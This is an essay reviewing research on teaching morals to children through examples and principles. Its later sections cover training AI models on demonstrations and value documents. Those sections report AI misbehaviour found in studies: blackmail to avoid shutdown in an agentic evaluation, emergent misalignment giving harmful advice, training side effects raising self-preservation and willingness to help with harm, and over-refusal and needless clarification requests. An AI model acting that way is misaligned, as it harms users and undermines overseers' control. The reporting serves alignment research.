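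The content of the preaching also matters. Eisenberg and Geisheker (1979), in *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*, had adults give third- and fourth-graders a short talk about sharing that appealed to empathy, appealed to what people ought to do, or was neutral. The children could then donate part of their earnings anonymously. The empathy talk made them significantly more generous, whoever gave it. Good examples were less reliable. In a further study of 77 third-graders, children who saw a generous but incompetent adult gave less than the control group.

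The findings are also less consistent than the best-known experiments suggest. In some experiments, neither what the adult said nor what the adult did significantly affected what children gave.

### Parents and giving at home

Strangers are a poor substitute for parents in experiments on giving, so in *Give as I give*, Blake, Corbit and colleagues (2016) had parents in rural India and the United States make either a generous or a selfish donation while their children watched. The children then donated in private. In both countries, children gave less after seeing a parent be selfish.

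The effect of a parent's example is harder to find outside the laboratory. Wilhelm, Osili and Han (2023) note in *Data and Codes for "Charitable giving role-modeling"* that experiments show adults' giving has a causal effect on children's giving, but an earlier analysis of families in a natural setting suggested that parents' giving had no causal effect on their adolescents' giving.

Talking to children about giving may do more. *Women Give 2013*, as summarised by the fundraising organisation America's Charities, followed 903 children aged 8 to 19 over two periods five years apart. Children whose parents talked to them about giving were 20% more likely to give than those whose parents did not, even after the researchers accounted for whether the household donated.

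This does not necessarily contradict Bryan and Walbek's experiment, in which children followed actions and ignored speeches, because those children watched the adult give. At home, a parent may donate every month from a bank account without the children knowing, so they learn of the example only if someone mentions it. A conversation about giving can both convey a principle and tell a child about the example, and the survey can't separate the two. It also can't rule out that parents talk more about charity with children who are already interested in it.

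### Explaining how an act affects someone else

When a child snatches a toy, a parent can take it away, say "no snatching", or point out that the other child is crying because he was still playing with it. Psychologists call the third response *other-oriented induction*. It gives the child a principle and the reason for it while she has an example in front of her. It may help her care about what is right as well as know it, because the reason directs her attention to a person rather than a rule.

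Martin Hoffman, who did much to develop this idea, reported in 1963 that children were more considerate when their mothers used this kind of discipline. Olejnik (1971) reviews this and similar findings in *Antecedents of Generosity in Nursery School Children* and adds his own study. He gave 78 four-year-olds 18 sweets each and let them put some in a tin for "needy children" while he was out of the room. He also asked their parents how strongly they would reward or punish 24 kinds of behaviour. Some parents put more weight on doing good, for example by praising a child for sharing or scolding one who didn't, while others emphasised avoiding wrong. Children whose parents emphasised doing good gave away more sweets.

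Such studies are correlational, a weakness that Rottman and colleagues point out in much of the research on moral upbringing. Considerate children are easier to reason with, so the child's character may shape the parent's discipline rather than the reverse. Parents also pass on their genes, and those who explain patiently probably differ from other parents in many ways. Eisenberg and Geisheker's experiment helps here because they chose which talk each child heard. The talk that appealed to empathy worked, which shows that a few sentences about other people's feelings can change what a child does in the next few minutes. No experiment has settled whether years of such sentences produce a considerate adult.

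### Stories about lying

Stories let a teacher show a child conduct that rarely occurs when the teacher needs an example of it. They also usually contain both an example and a principle, since the hero acts and someone draws a lesson from it.

In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014) tested three famous stories on 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Each child played a game of guessing toys by their sounds. The experimenter put out a new toy, told the child not to look at it, and left the room for a minute. Hidden cameras showed that 198 children peeked. The experimenter came back, covered the toy and read the child a story. In "Pinocchio", a puppet's nose grows when he lies. In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", a shepherd boy lies so often that nobody believes him when a real wolf comes to eat him. In "George Washington and the Cherry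 Tree", George admits to his father that he cut down the tree, and his father praises him for his honesty. A control group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare". Finally, the experimenter asked whether the child had peeked.

Only the Washington story made a significant difference. Among children who had peeked, the odds of confessing were about three times as high for those who heard it as for the control group. Lee and colleagues call the effect modest and put the reduction in lying at about 18%.

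They suspected that the happy ending was responsible, so they read another 60 children a version in which George lies, his father finds out, and George loses his axe. This version had no significant effect. It still had the tree, the father and the awkward question, so resemblance to the child's own situation can't explain why the original worked. Victoria Talwar, one of the researchers, argues in McGill University's *Stories that motivate children to be honest* that the original worked because it both states and demonstrates the desired behaviour. The other stories show only what happens to liars. Her explanation fits the finding that worked examples of correct solutions usually teach more than examples of mistakes, and Olejnik's finding about parents who emphasise doing good.

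The children may instead have learned that confessing is safe. George's father is pleased with him for confessing, so a child who has just peeked may hope that the experimenter will be pleased too. That lesson would not help much when telling the truth will get the child into trouble.

Before asking about the toy, the experimenter also told children in the Washington group to be like George, and told the others not to be like Pinocchio or the shepherd boy. Lee and colleagues accept that the story might not work without that instruction, and they tested only the story's immediate effect.

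### Beavers, stickers and fairness

Children often understand a story's lesson but apply it only to the characters. *Explaining the moral of the story* (Walker and Lombrozo, 2017) describes a study in which five-year-olds watched a television programme about a three-legged dog whom the other characters at first feared and then accepted. Asked for the lesson, the children answered, in effect, that one should be kind to three-legged dogs. Walker and Lombrozo cite this as evidence that young children take a story at face value. Rottman and colleagues add that some children who saw the programme became less tolerant of people with disabilities.

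Rottman and colleagues studied the problem using a question people disagree about, whether everyone should get the same or those who do more should get more. Children aged six to eight heard about two other children, one who had finished a quarter of a task and one who had finished three-quarters, and divided eight prizes between them. The researchers then argued for whichever principle the child had not followed, and a second experimenter asked the child to make a similar division.

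The researchers first read a book of facts about beavers to one group of children, to see how many would change their minds anyway. They then ran three experiments with different lessons.

| What the children heard | Switched principle |
|---|---|
| Facts about beavers | 22% |
| A story about how beavers should divide their wood | 23% |
| A 59-word statement about how to divide the stickers | 67% |
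| A story or a video about prizes in an art class, tested the same day | 47% |
| The same story or video, tested about three weeks later | 59% |

The story about the beavers stated its principle plainly and gave reasons, but it did not change how the children divided the prizes. They understood the story, and most agreed that *beavers* should divide wood the way the book recommended. Neither the principle nor the example transferred, because the children learned the principle as a fact about beavers.

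The short statement worked far better, but it was about what the children had just done. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used two versions of the same lesson in the third experiment: a story about an art teacher who changes how she gives out prizes, and a video in which the teacher says the same thing in her own words. The two did about equally well. How close the lesson was to the new case therefore seems to have mattered much more than whether it was told as a story. The first two experiments also compared appeals to feelings with appeals to principle, and these did about equally well.

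The lasting effect is encouraging, but the third experiment left out 21 children who couldn't say what the teacher had thought was fair, so its figures cover only those who followed the lesson. Also, the group that heard facts about beavers took its second test the same day, so nobody knows how many children would have switched after three weeks without any lesson.

The prizes were also for other people, so the children had nothing to lose. Rottman and colleagues chose this design to measure beliefs about fairness without interference from selfishness. The experiment therefore shows how to change a child's idea of what is fair, but not how to make the child act on it when the prizes are her own. A parent may also worry about how easily adults could talk children into either principle, though equality was perhaps a little easier to teach than merit.

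### Asking children to explain

Walker and Lombrozo tried to help children look beyond the surface details of a story by asking them why its events happened. In one story, a short character named Jocko visits a town of tall people. They laugh at him and won't play with him, but later they change their minds and everyone has a wonderful time.

In their second experiment, 96 children aged five and six heard this story or another one. The experimenter stopped in the middle and at the end. She asked one group to explain what had happened ("why was Jocko sad?"), asked another only to confirm it ("was Jocko sad?"), and told the third the answer, ending with the moral that it is okay to be friends with people who are different from you.

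The children then did five tasks. In the hardest, they chose which of two new stories matched the lesson. One was about Jocko and the tall people again but had a different moral. The matching story was about Jenny, who walks on her hands. At first, the other children won't walk to school with her. In another task, the experimenter described a problem of her own. She told children who had heard a story about working together that she and her brother had one dollar each and wanted to buy their mother flowers. Small flowers cost one dollar and big bunches cost two.

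| Average or share of the group | Explained | Heard the moral | Confirmed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score over all five tasks | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Applied the lesson to the experimenter's problem | 84% | 72% | 63% |

Across all the tasks, children who explained did better than those who heard the moral or confirmed events, and hearing the moral gave no significant advantage over confirming events. On the experimenter's problem alone, the only significant difference was between explaining and confirming.

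Only 9% of the explanations at the end of the story mentioned the lesson, and most children said something about the plot. The children who explained also remembered the story no better than the others, so explaining had not simply made them pay more attention. Walker and Lombrozo think that looking for a reason leads children to prefer broad, simple ones, which draws them away from details such as Jocko's height. Better physics students similarly used principles to explain the steps of an example, but here the children benefited even from poor explanations.

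These results seem to conflict with those of Rottman and colleagues, who found that telling children directly worked very well. But Rottman and colleagues told children how to divide prizes and then asked them to divide prizes, whereas Walker and Lombrozo told children the moral of a story and asked them to find it in a different one. Direct telling is probably enough when the new case resembles the old one, and explaining becomes more useful as the cases become less alike.

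None of the five tasks tested how children behave. A child with a brother and a dollar could see that buying the big bunch of flowers was a good idea, whatever story the child had just heard. Even among the children who had only confirmed events, 63% gave an answer that fitted the lesson of their story. Letting a short boy join a game while one's friends are laughing at him is much harder, and the experiment did not test whether children would do it.

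### Heroes within reach

If a good example works partly by showing that a sacrifice is possible, it matters who makes the sacrifice. Schools often teach about extraordinary people, but a pupil can admire someone who spent her life helping the poor and still conclude that only saints can be that good.

In 2017, Hyemin Han and colleagues compared the two kinds of hero in *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars in Promoting Voluntary Service Engagement*. Students who learned about people like themselves doing manageable amounts of good, such as a fellow student who volunteered, later did more voluntary service than students who learned about extraordinary figures. The Washington story fits this pattern despite its famous hero, because it shows him as a child doing something any child can do, admitting that he broke something.

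Attainable examples, however, can set too low a standard. A pupil who sees only modest generosity may conclude that no one can ask for more, just as the apprentice who heard only about damaged cars came to think that honesty was about damage.

### Ethics courses and what students eat

Adults mostly receive formal moral teaching in professional training, such as research ethics courses for scientists. These courses often use cases, such as a researcher who wants to leave an awkward result out of a paper. A 2017 meta-analysis by Logan Watts and colleagues found that ethics courses in the sciences produced moderate improvements on average. But the studies behind such averages mostly measure knowledge, attitudes or judgements about written cases, so they provide much less evidence about how scientists later behave in their own research.

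Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, had reason to doubt that studying ethics changes how people behave. He and Joshua Rust had found that ethics professors behaved about as well as other professors. The ethicists were more likely to say that eating meat was wrong, but they did not seem to eat less of it.

Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer then ran a rare experiment on real behaviour, published in 2020. They assigned students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic in a small class. Afterwards, students who had studied the ethics of eating meat bought less meat on campus than before, while those who had studied charity did not change how much they bought.

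This is better evidence than most of the research on children. The students paid with their own money, had no teacher watching, and gave up something they liked. They also had an argument to go on. A typical one runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to cause serious suffering without a good reason.
2. Factory farming causes animals serious suffering.
3. Enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason.
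4. So it is wrong to support factory farming by buying its meat.

Nearly every student already accepts the argument's first step. The argument shows students that a principle they hold covers a case they had not applied it to. The lesson on the law of large numbers also worked by extending an idea that people already had.

The video complicates this, because footage of farms is a vivid example. In a follow-up, the same researchers had all the students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism, but showed only half of them a film with farm footage. Meat purchases fell again. The film made no detectable difference to the students' opinions, and its effect on their purchases was uncertain. So the argument and discussion appear to account for a good part of the effect.

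The lesson and the test were both about meat, though, so the transfer was fairly near. Neither experiment shows that the students became more careful about the suffering they cause in other ways, such as through the clothes they buy.

### Whether moral competence consists of principles

The practical question depends on an older one about what a good person knows. If moral knowledge consists of principles, then examples are a way to convey them, and a teacher who can state a principle can teach it more directly. But if it consists of something else, stating principles may teach the wrong thing.

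The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends the second view, which philosophers call *particularism*. A principle such as "truthfulness counts in favour of an act" implies that truthfulness counts the same way every time. Dancy's main argument is that reasons do not work like this. Suppose a man phones a garage to ask when his former wife will collect her car, and the apprentice knows that he has threatened her. The truth of an answer is normally a reason to give it, but here it is a reason not to, because only a true answer would help him find her. If any feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, Dancy argues, then no list of principles captures what a good person knows. On his view, she has learned to see which features matter in the case in front of her, and she can do so without a rule.

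One reply from *generalists*, who think that morality does rest on principles, is that the example only shows that the principle was too short. "Give people true answers, unless the answer would help them to harm someone" deals with the phone call. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued along these lines that reasons can depend on context and still follow principles. Particularists will answer that each new case will need another exception. A principle with forty exceptions may be correct, but no apprentice could memorize it or use it on the phone.

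Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith point out that people meet a limited number of right and wrong acts and then judge new ones, with a fair amount of agreement. This would be impossible, they argue, unless some pattern connected the acts, and a statement of that pattern would be a principle. The argument is strong against anyone who thinks that each case is entirely new, but weaker against Dancy, who can say that people learn patterns they cannot state. Most people can recognise a friend's handwriting, for example, but could not write down a rule that would let a stranger do it.

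Brad Hooker objects that particularists are harder to trust because they don't commit to rules. A customer who leaves her car at a garage wants to know in advance that the owner will tell her about any damage. If he promises only to judge each case on its merits, she has less to rely on, even if his judgement is excellent, because she can't check it. Rules let people predict what others will do. A particularist can reply that we predict our friends quite well without knowing any rules they follow, but customers rarely know a garage owner that well.

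Much of this dispute is about what moral knowledge is, which experiments on teaching can't settle. A particularist could accept that beginners need rules, and a generalist could accept that they learn the rules best from cases. The beaver story suggests that stating a principle isn't enough, since the children accepted the principle but didn't apply it beyond the beavers. General ideas still seem to play a part, because the children who did best in Walker and Lombrozo's results were those who moved furthest from the details.

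### Reasoning from settled cases

*Casuistry* is a way to use cases without giving up general guidance. A casuist begins with a case on which everyone agrees, changes one circumstance at a time, and asks whether the change makes a difference. Catholic priests developed the method to advise people in confession, and judges in common-law countries reason similarly from precedents.

The garage owner could start with the cracked mirror, which he and the apprentice agree he had to tell the customer about, and then change the details. Suppose the garage had instead scratched the underside of the car, where nobody would look. The damage is smaller, but the customer still can't discover it for herself, so perhaps he should still tell her. Now suppose the owner finds a scratch and doesn't know whether the garage made it. He no longer has anything to confess, though he might still mention it. Finally,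 suppose a mechanic leaves a fingerprint on the window and wipes it off, which nobody thinks the customer needs to hear about.

This is close to learning by comparing cases, except that the casuist chooses pairs that differ in only one detail. So the apprentice learns that visibility doesn't matter much, that responsibility matters somewhat, and that trivial harm the garage has already put right doesn't count.

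Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived casuistry, or moral reasoning from cases, in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), drawing on their experience with an American commission on the ethics of medical research. Its members, who came from different religions and professions, often agreed on what researchers should do in a particular kind of case but disagreed about which principles made it right. This suggests that a group that wants to teach shared values may find it easier to agree on examples than on principles.

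Casuistry got its bad name in the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal accused Jesuits of using it to excuse almost anything by comparing it with something harmless. The garage owner could do the same. If he starts from the fingerprint and moves in small steps through a smear of grease, a faint mark and a light scratch, he may reach the cracked mirror without finding a reason to phone the customer. To stop him, the apprentice would have to say what changed along the way, for example that the customer will now have to pay for a repair, and saying that is already close to stating a principle.

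## Training AI on demonstrations of good conduct

An apprentice who can say what changed between two cases is already close to stating a principle. Demonstration training doesn't require a language model to say anything of the kind. Developers give the model thousands of conversations in which an assistant behaves well, and training adjusts the model to make this sum small:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

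Here x is everything before the assistant's reply, such as the user's message, and yₜ is the token at position t in the reply. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that it usually covers only the reply. The sum has no term for why a good assistant would write that reply.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 messages in which a garage tells customers about unfinished work. The model could fit these messages equally well by learning to be honest, to mention missing parts, or to write whatever will prevent a complaint. These would lead to different replies only in cases the data left out, such as when a customer asks whether he really needs the expensive tyres. *Motive* here means whatever in the model produces its behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in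 later use, depending on the motive behind it.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which of two explanations a model prefers when the examples fit both. The model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices that a user had made between two AI tools. The user's favourite always combined the same value with the same trivial feature. For example, it might avoid harm and use formal language, while the rejected tool promoted justice and used informal language. The test question then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would prefer a tool that avoided harm but used informal language or one that promoted justice and used formal language.

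Across nine models, the prediction followed the value only 30% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The rate barely changed with more examples, from 31% with the fewest to 30% with 20 or 40. The Bayesian calculation for the garage owner's phone calls explains why. Each choice fits "avoids harm" and "uses formal language" equally well, so even 40 choices leave the odds between them unchanged. The benchmark therefore measures the models' odds before any examples, which were more than two to one in favour of the trivial feature.

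Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they kept mentioning the trivial features in their reasoning. The models could match tools to values accurately when the researchers named the values, but they had difficulty working out from the choices which value was involved.

This test is a worst case because its examples always pair a value with a style, which real data rarely does. A model that follows the style isn't clearly wrong, either, since a user who always picks formal tools may simply like formality. People checked the materials but didn't take the test, so there is no human score for comparison. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, are also old, and they saw the examples in a prompt instead of training on them. Still, the result suggests that if every honest reply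 in a set of demonstrations is long and apologetic, the writer should add some that are short and cheerful.

### How narrow examples spread

Training on narrow examples can also change a model's behavior broadly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new programming tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained of boredom, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make the user woozy. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning at odds with what its developers and users want, compared with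 none before the training. For the newer GPT-4.1, about 50% were misaligned. Researchers call this spread *emergent misalignment*.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for flawed code, for example for a lesson on security. Although only the requests differed, this model did not become broadly misaligned. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, but supplying them for a class is helpful. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's perceived intent matters as well as the content of its replies.

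Misaligned answers were more common when the test questions resembled the training data in format, such as when the model had to answer in code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how well it would answer particular questions afterwards. So the model's earlier associations seem to influence where a lesson spreads.

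Good conduct learned from examples can also extend to situations the examples don't cover. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a small model trained only to be helpful. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful replies and 500 good replies to requests involving one kind of harm, either harassment or illegal acts. The resulting models handled harmful requests in general much better than the original did, including kinds that the researchers had filtered out of the training data.

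The models also picked up an ethical outlook. Del Pinal and colleagues revised the replies to fit one of four constitutions, three of them based on ethical theories that judge acts by their consequences, by duties or by virtues. A model trained on only a narrow set of consequentialist replies later agreed more with statements about consequences than with statements about duty. The replies presumably contained enough of the theory's reasoning for the model to extend it.

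Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, found a similar spread at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training with conversations about health in which a grader rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The model outperformed a comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including one for cheating on programming tasks that have no honest solution. The result shows that good conduct can spread from one field to others, but the study used reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that demonstrations would have the same effect.

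### Refusing a temptation and explaining why

Anthropic studied what demonstrations teach because its Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in the agentic misalignment evaluation, a test in which an AI agent learns that a company is about to shut it down. Kutasov and colleagues attributed this largely to the safety training data, nearly all of which was ordinary chat in which the assistant had no email or other tools. Good behaviour in chat had not transferred well to work with tools.

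The team first had Claude invent scenarios very similar to the test, in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent resisted the temptation and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Even with such similar training cases, the rate of harmful actions on the test fell only from 22% to 15%.

The team then had Claude write new replies with an extra passage in its instructions, such as one telling it to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the passage before training. In the new replies, Claude still refused the temptation, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation.

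Two of the published transcripts show the difference. In one from the first set, an AI that inspects damaged boats is competing with a rival system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The agent writes at length about the safety of the boats, then rejects sabotage in a couple of sentences. In one from the second set, an agent could improve its standing by altering performance data. It admits that the company is judging it by an unfair measure, but reasons that changing the figures would be falsification, so it decides to record the problem openly and raise it through the proper channels.

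| Training data | Amount of text | Harmful actions on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Temptations refused | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Temptations refused, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most striking. Nobody tempts the AI in these conversations. In one, the user protects a power grid from hackers. Staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay, so he asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to name a figure because the decision needs people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It asks what caused an earlier accident in which an automatic response cut off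 47,000 customers. It also suggests letting easily reversible defences run immediately and preparing approvals for familiar attacks in advance.

Training on such advice worked as well on the test as training on 28 times as much text about temptations. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of behaviour than the models trained on temptations. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the invented temptations, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the temptations.

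Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that a model must learn why good conduct makes sense. All the training data in the table consisted of examples, so the result does not show that principles work better than examples. The table compares replies with little discussion of ethics to replies with more, which resembles comparing worked examples without reasons to worked examples with them.

Even the effect of the reasons is hard to isolate. The extra instructions also changed what the agent did, since it now documented problems and reported them to the people in charge. The advice data differed from the temptations in subject and form, and Claude had rewritten the answers to fit the company's constitution. To test the reasons alone, a researcher would have to delete them from one set of replies and leave every action unchanged. The amount of data is a less likely explanation, because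 the team got similar results when it repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set.

Stated reasons could help in a fairly simple way. They are part of the reply, so training makes the model more likely to write them, and each later word depends on the earlier ones. A model that has just written that blackmail would be manipulative is less likely to threaten anyone. The transcripts fit this explanation. In one test, after training on the advice data, the model went through five options, including blackmail and gossip about the executive's affair, and gave reasons against them before deciding to accept the shutdown. The explanation is also worrying, because a model that learned to write good reasons might not behave as well when it has to act without writing any.

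### Asking what "1+1" means

A set of demonstrations can teach a lesson that no single demonstration contains. Google DeepMind found this in 2026 when it trained Gemini 3 Flash to show a short list of desirable traits. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote questions to test each trait, answered them with the trait in its instructions, and revised the answers. The team then removed the instructions and trained Gemini 3 Flash on the conversations.

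One trait was "appropriate agency", which includes asking for clarification when a request is unclear. The team wrote examples in which a user asked something vague and the assistant asked what the user meant. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

A model trained only on examples of asking for clarification when a question is vague can learn to ask every time. Suppose the training penalty depends only on whether a reply begins by asking or by answering. A model that asks 99% of the time on all questions has a penalty of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, on each vague question. A model that asks only when a question is vague has the same penalty, so training on vague questions alone doesn't favor either one. On a clear question that the assistant simply answers, the first model's penalty is −ln 0.01, or about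 4.6, while the second model's stays near 0.01. Adding a few hundred plain questions with plain answers would therefore make a large difference. DeepMind's team says that too much data of the form "if X then Y" teaches "always do Y", and it found that mixing ordinary conversations into the data helped a lot.

Leaving out ordinary tasks also made some models worse at using tools, since none of the new conversations involved tool use. Such a model can score well on a test of whether an agent will do something harmful with its tools simply because it has lost the ability to use them.

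DeepMind then built a way to find hidden patterns in the data. A language model reads batches of conversations and lists recurring habits, and another step counts how common each one is. One habit was to open a reply by validating the user's feelings. The team suspected that this made the model too ready to agree with people who had delusions, so they removed the conversations that opened this way and retrained the model. The share of the model's replies that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, but the model did no better on the test about delusions, so the suspicion was probably wrong, at least for this model. The experiment also shows that a model can learn a habit from its examples without any change in its test score.

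After the team improved the data, training on the conversations helped in situations very different from those in the examples. The examples were single exchanges in which a user wanted advice. The four tests were a long conversation with a client who had delusions, a task that the model could complete only by breaking a rule, the agentic misalignment evaluation, and an auditor that spent five turns trying to make the model abandon a trait. Conversation training improved results on all four, although some gains were small. Adding documents about the traits helped further on most tests. The team also tried pairing each good reply with a worse one for the model to avoid, but this was harder to run and not consistently better.

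### Separating the values from the format

When a model behaves better after training on thousands of synthetic conversations, the cause may be their typical length, tone and layout as well as the values in them. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, found a way to separate these effects. They began with examples of harmful requests, some refused and some fulfilled, but what the model learned from these generalised poorly to new *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They then made two versions of advice and stories like those of Kutasov and colleagues.

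One version followed Claude's constitution. The other followed an invented handbook on careful work, which had sections such as "Mistakes and spoiled work" but nothing about ethics, honesty or harm. Users in the first version faced dilemmas, while users in the second wanted help with things like gardening or planning a trip. The same model wrote both versions in nearly the same steps, and each had about 18,000 documents and 45 million tokens. Lowet and Kurzeja also removed telltale phrases. For example, they cut the share of system prompts in the constitution's conversations that opened with "Deployment context:" from a third to under 1%.

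They used each version to train an *adapter*, a small set of changes that developers can add to a model's parameters without altering the rest. Both adapters started from the same point, so the researchers could subtract one from the other:

ΔW = ΔW(constitution) − ΔW(careful work)

Features the two sets of documents shared, such as tone and layout, should largely cancel out, so any remaining difference should come mostly from the values.

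The careful-work adapter made a small Qwen model easier to jailbreak, even though its training documents contained nothing objectionable. The constitution adapter made the model harder to jailbreak. Against multi-turn attacks, it raised the rate of successful defence by about 15 percentage points, and the difference between the adapters raised it by about 30. So the format had offset part of the benefit of the values, and comparing the constitution adapter only with the original model would underestimate what its content taught.

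The model was better defended, but it also refused harmless requests more often, by 10 to 18 percentage points. The subtraction is also imperfect. The careful-work documents avoided conflicts between people, so the remainder includes the effect of discussing dilemmas at all, whichever values settle them. Nearly nine-tenths of the text was stories, so this tests examples in general more than conversations. The same control would work just as well for conversations alone, and most studies of demonstration training lack one.

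### Side effects on other values

Even a dataset that teaches the intended value can change others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models on 50 demonstrations of one trait at a time and measured how 23 other traits changed. Demonstrations of cooperation made the models more willing to help with harmful requests and more inclined to favour punishment. Demonstrations of an ethics of duty increased self-preservation, and demonstrations of an ethics of virtue increased spitefulness. These effects went in the same direction in all three models. Across all the methods they tried, the typical side effect was about a quarter as large as the effect on the trait being taught. They ran each combination only once, so any single figure could be partly luck.

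Some of these effects make sense in hindsight. For example, a very cooperative assistant may well cooperate with someone who wants to do harm. But few developers would have expected training in virtue to make a model more spiteful. When Claude Opus 5.5 tried to predict the side effects from a description of the experiment and the tests, its predictions had a rank correlation of at most about 0.35 with the results, where 1 means the predicted order was exactly right and 0 means it had no relation to the actual order. Results from running the same training on other models were much better predictors, with a correlation of 0.71.

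In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer could predict such effects more easily. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four models on 49 of them, one value at a time. In one version the models learned from demonstrations, and in another from pairs of better and worse replies. The researchers then tested each trained model in situations where two values conflicted and measured how often it acted on each of the 66.

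Their measure is the share of the possible change that took place. If a model acts on a value with frequency a before training on some other value and with frequency a′ afterwards, the score is

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a)/a if a′ < a

Suppose a model sides with candour in 60% of conflicts. If training it on loyalty raises this to 80%, the training has closed half of the gap to 100%, so the score is 0.5. If training lowers the figure to 45%, the score is −0.25.

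Similarity between the written descriptions of two values, as measured by a standard program for comparing texts, barely predicted the effect of one value on the other (a correlation of 0.05). Liu and colleagues then had each model write replies that applied a value and replies that violated it, and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity. Similarity between these records had a correlation of 0.45 with the effects. No measure of similarity could have exceeded a correlation of about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while the effect of loyalty on candour can differ from the effect of candour on loyalty.

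These records also helped predict whether a model would keep to a set of values under pressure. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated one of the values into the conversation and watched whether the model went along with it. Models were more likely to keep to their values when the six values had similar records (a correlation of 0.43), but similar descriptions gave no reliable advantage.

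Liu and colleagues used the descriptions of values only to make predictions, not to train models, so their results don't show that a model learns less from a description of a value than from examples of it. The results do mean that a developer can't foresee side effects by noting which values sound alike. Before training a model on loyalty, she could better predict the effect on its candour by comparing its internal activity when it writes loyal and disloyal replies with its activity when it writes candid and evasive ones. At a correlation of 0.45, her predictions would still often be wrong, so she would also have to test the trained model's candour.

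## Training AI on documents that state its values

Demonstrations show a language model what a good assistant does but leave open why the assistant does it. In document training, a developer tries to settle the motive by having the model read about it before training on conversations and demonstrations.

### From a constitution to thousands of documents

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used the charter of an invented sea-trading business as their constitution and split it into topics, such as a single rule. One language model planned documents for every combination of 36 settings and 68 formats, including logbooks, press releases and job descriptions. Other models wrote the documents, criticised their own drafts and rewrote them from scratch. A judge model then rejected any document that got a rule wrong or did not read like a real document.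 About 81% of the first 117,501 documents passed these and some simpler checks.

The researchers trained models on an equal mix of the documents and ordinary pretraining text. They then trained the models on general conversations, to make them answer like assistants, and finally on demonstrations of a particular task.

The quality of the documents seems to matter a great deal. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents as well as conversations. For weeks, the documents brought no benefit and often damaged the model's other abilities. Later attempts went better. For these, the team planned which trait each document would illustrate, what Gemini would do in it, and how a reader would learn why, for instance from a character quoting Gemini's explanation. The team also banned a recurring plot in which someone criticises Gemini and then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. It did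 not test these changes separately, so nobody knows which of them helped.

Kutasov and colleagues compared training on documents about Claude's constitution with training on conversations that had the same content. They turned each set of documents into conversations in which a user asked about the assistant's values and the assistant replied with a lightly reworded document. Models trained on the documents did better on factual questions about the constitution and were less likely to make things up. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

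The team's explanation is that a model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining, and what it learns from conversations is mainly how to use those facts. A model trained on conversations about an unfamiliar constitution may learn that the constitution is real, or that assistants invent answers to questions about it.

### The same cheeses, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues showed that documents can change what a model learns from demonstrations. They wrote two constitutions that recommended the same cheeses for different reasons. One recommended cream cheese over Brie because good things should be affordable, and the other because of loyalty to American culture. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents about a different constitution, and then trained both on identical conversations in which the assistant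 stated its taste in cheese.

The two models then differed on subjects that never came up in the conversations. The model trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The model trained on documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

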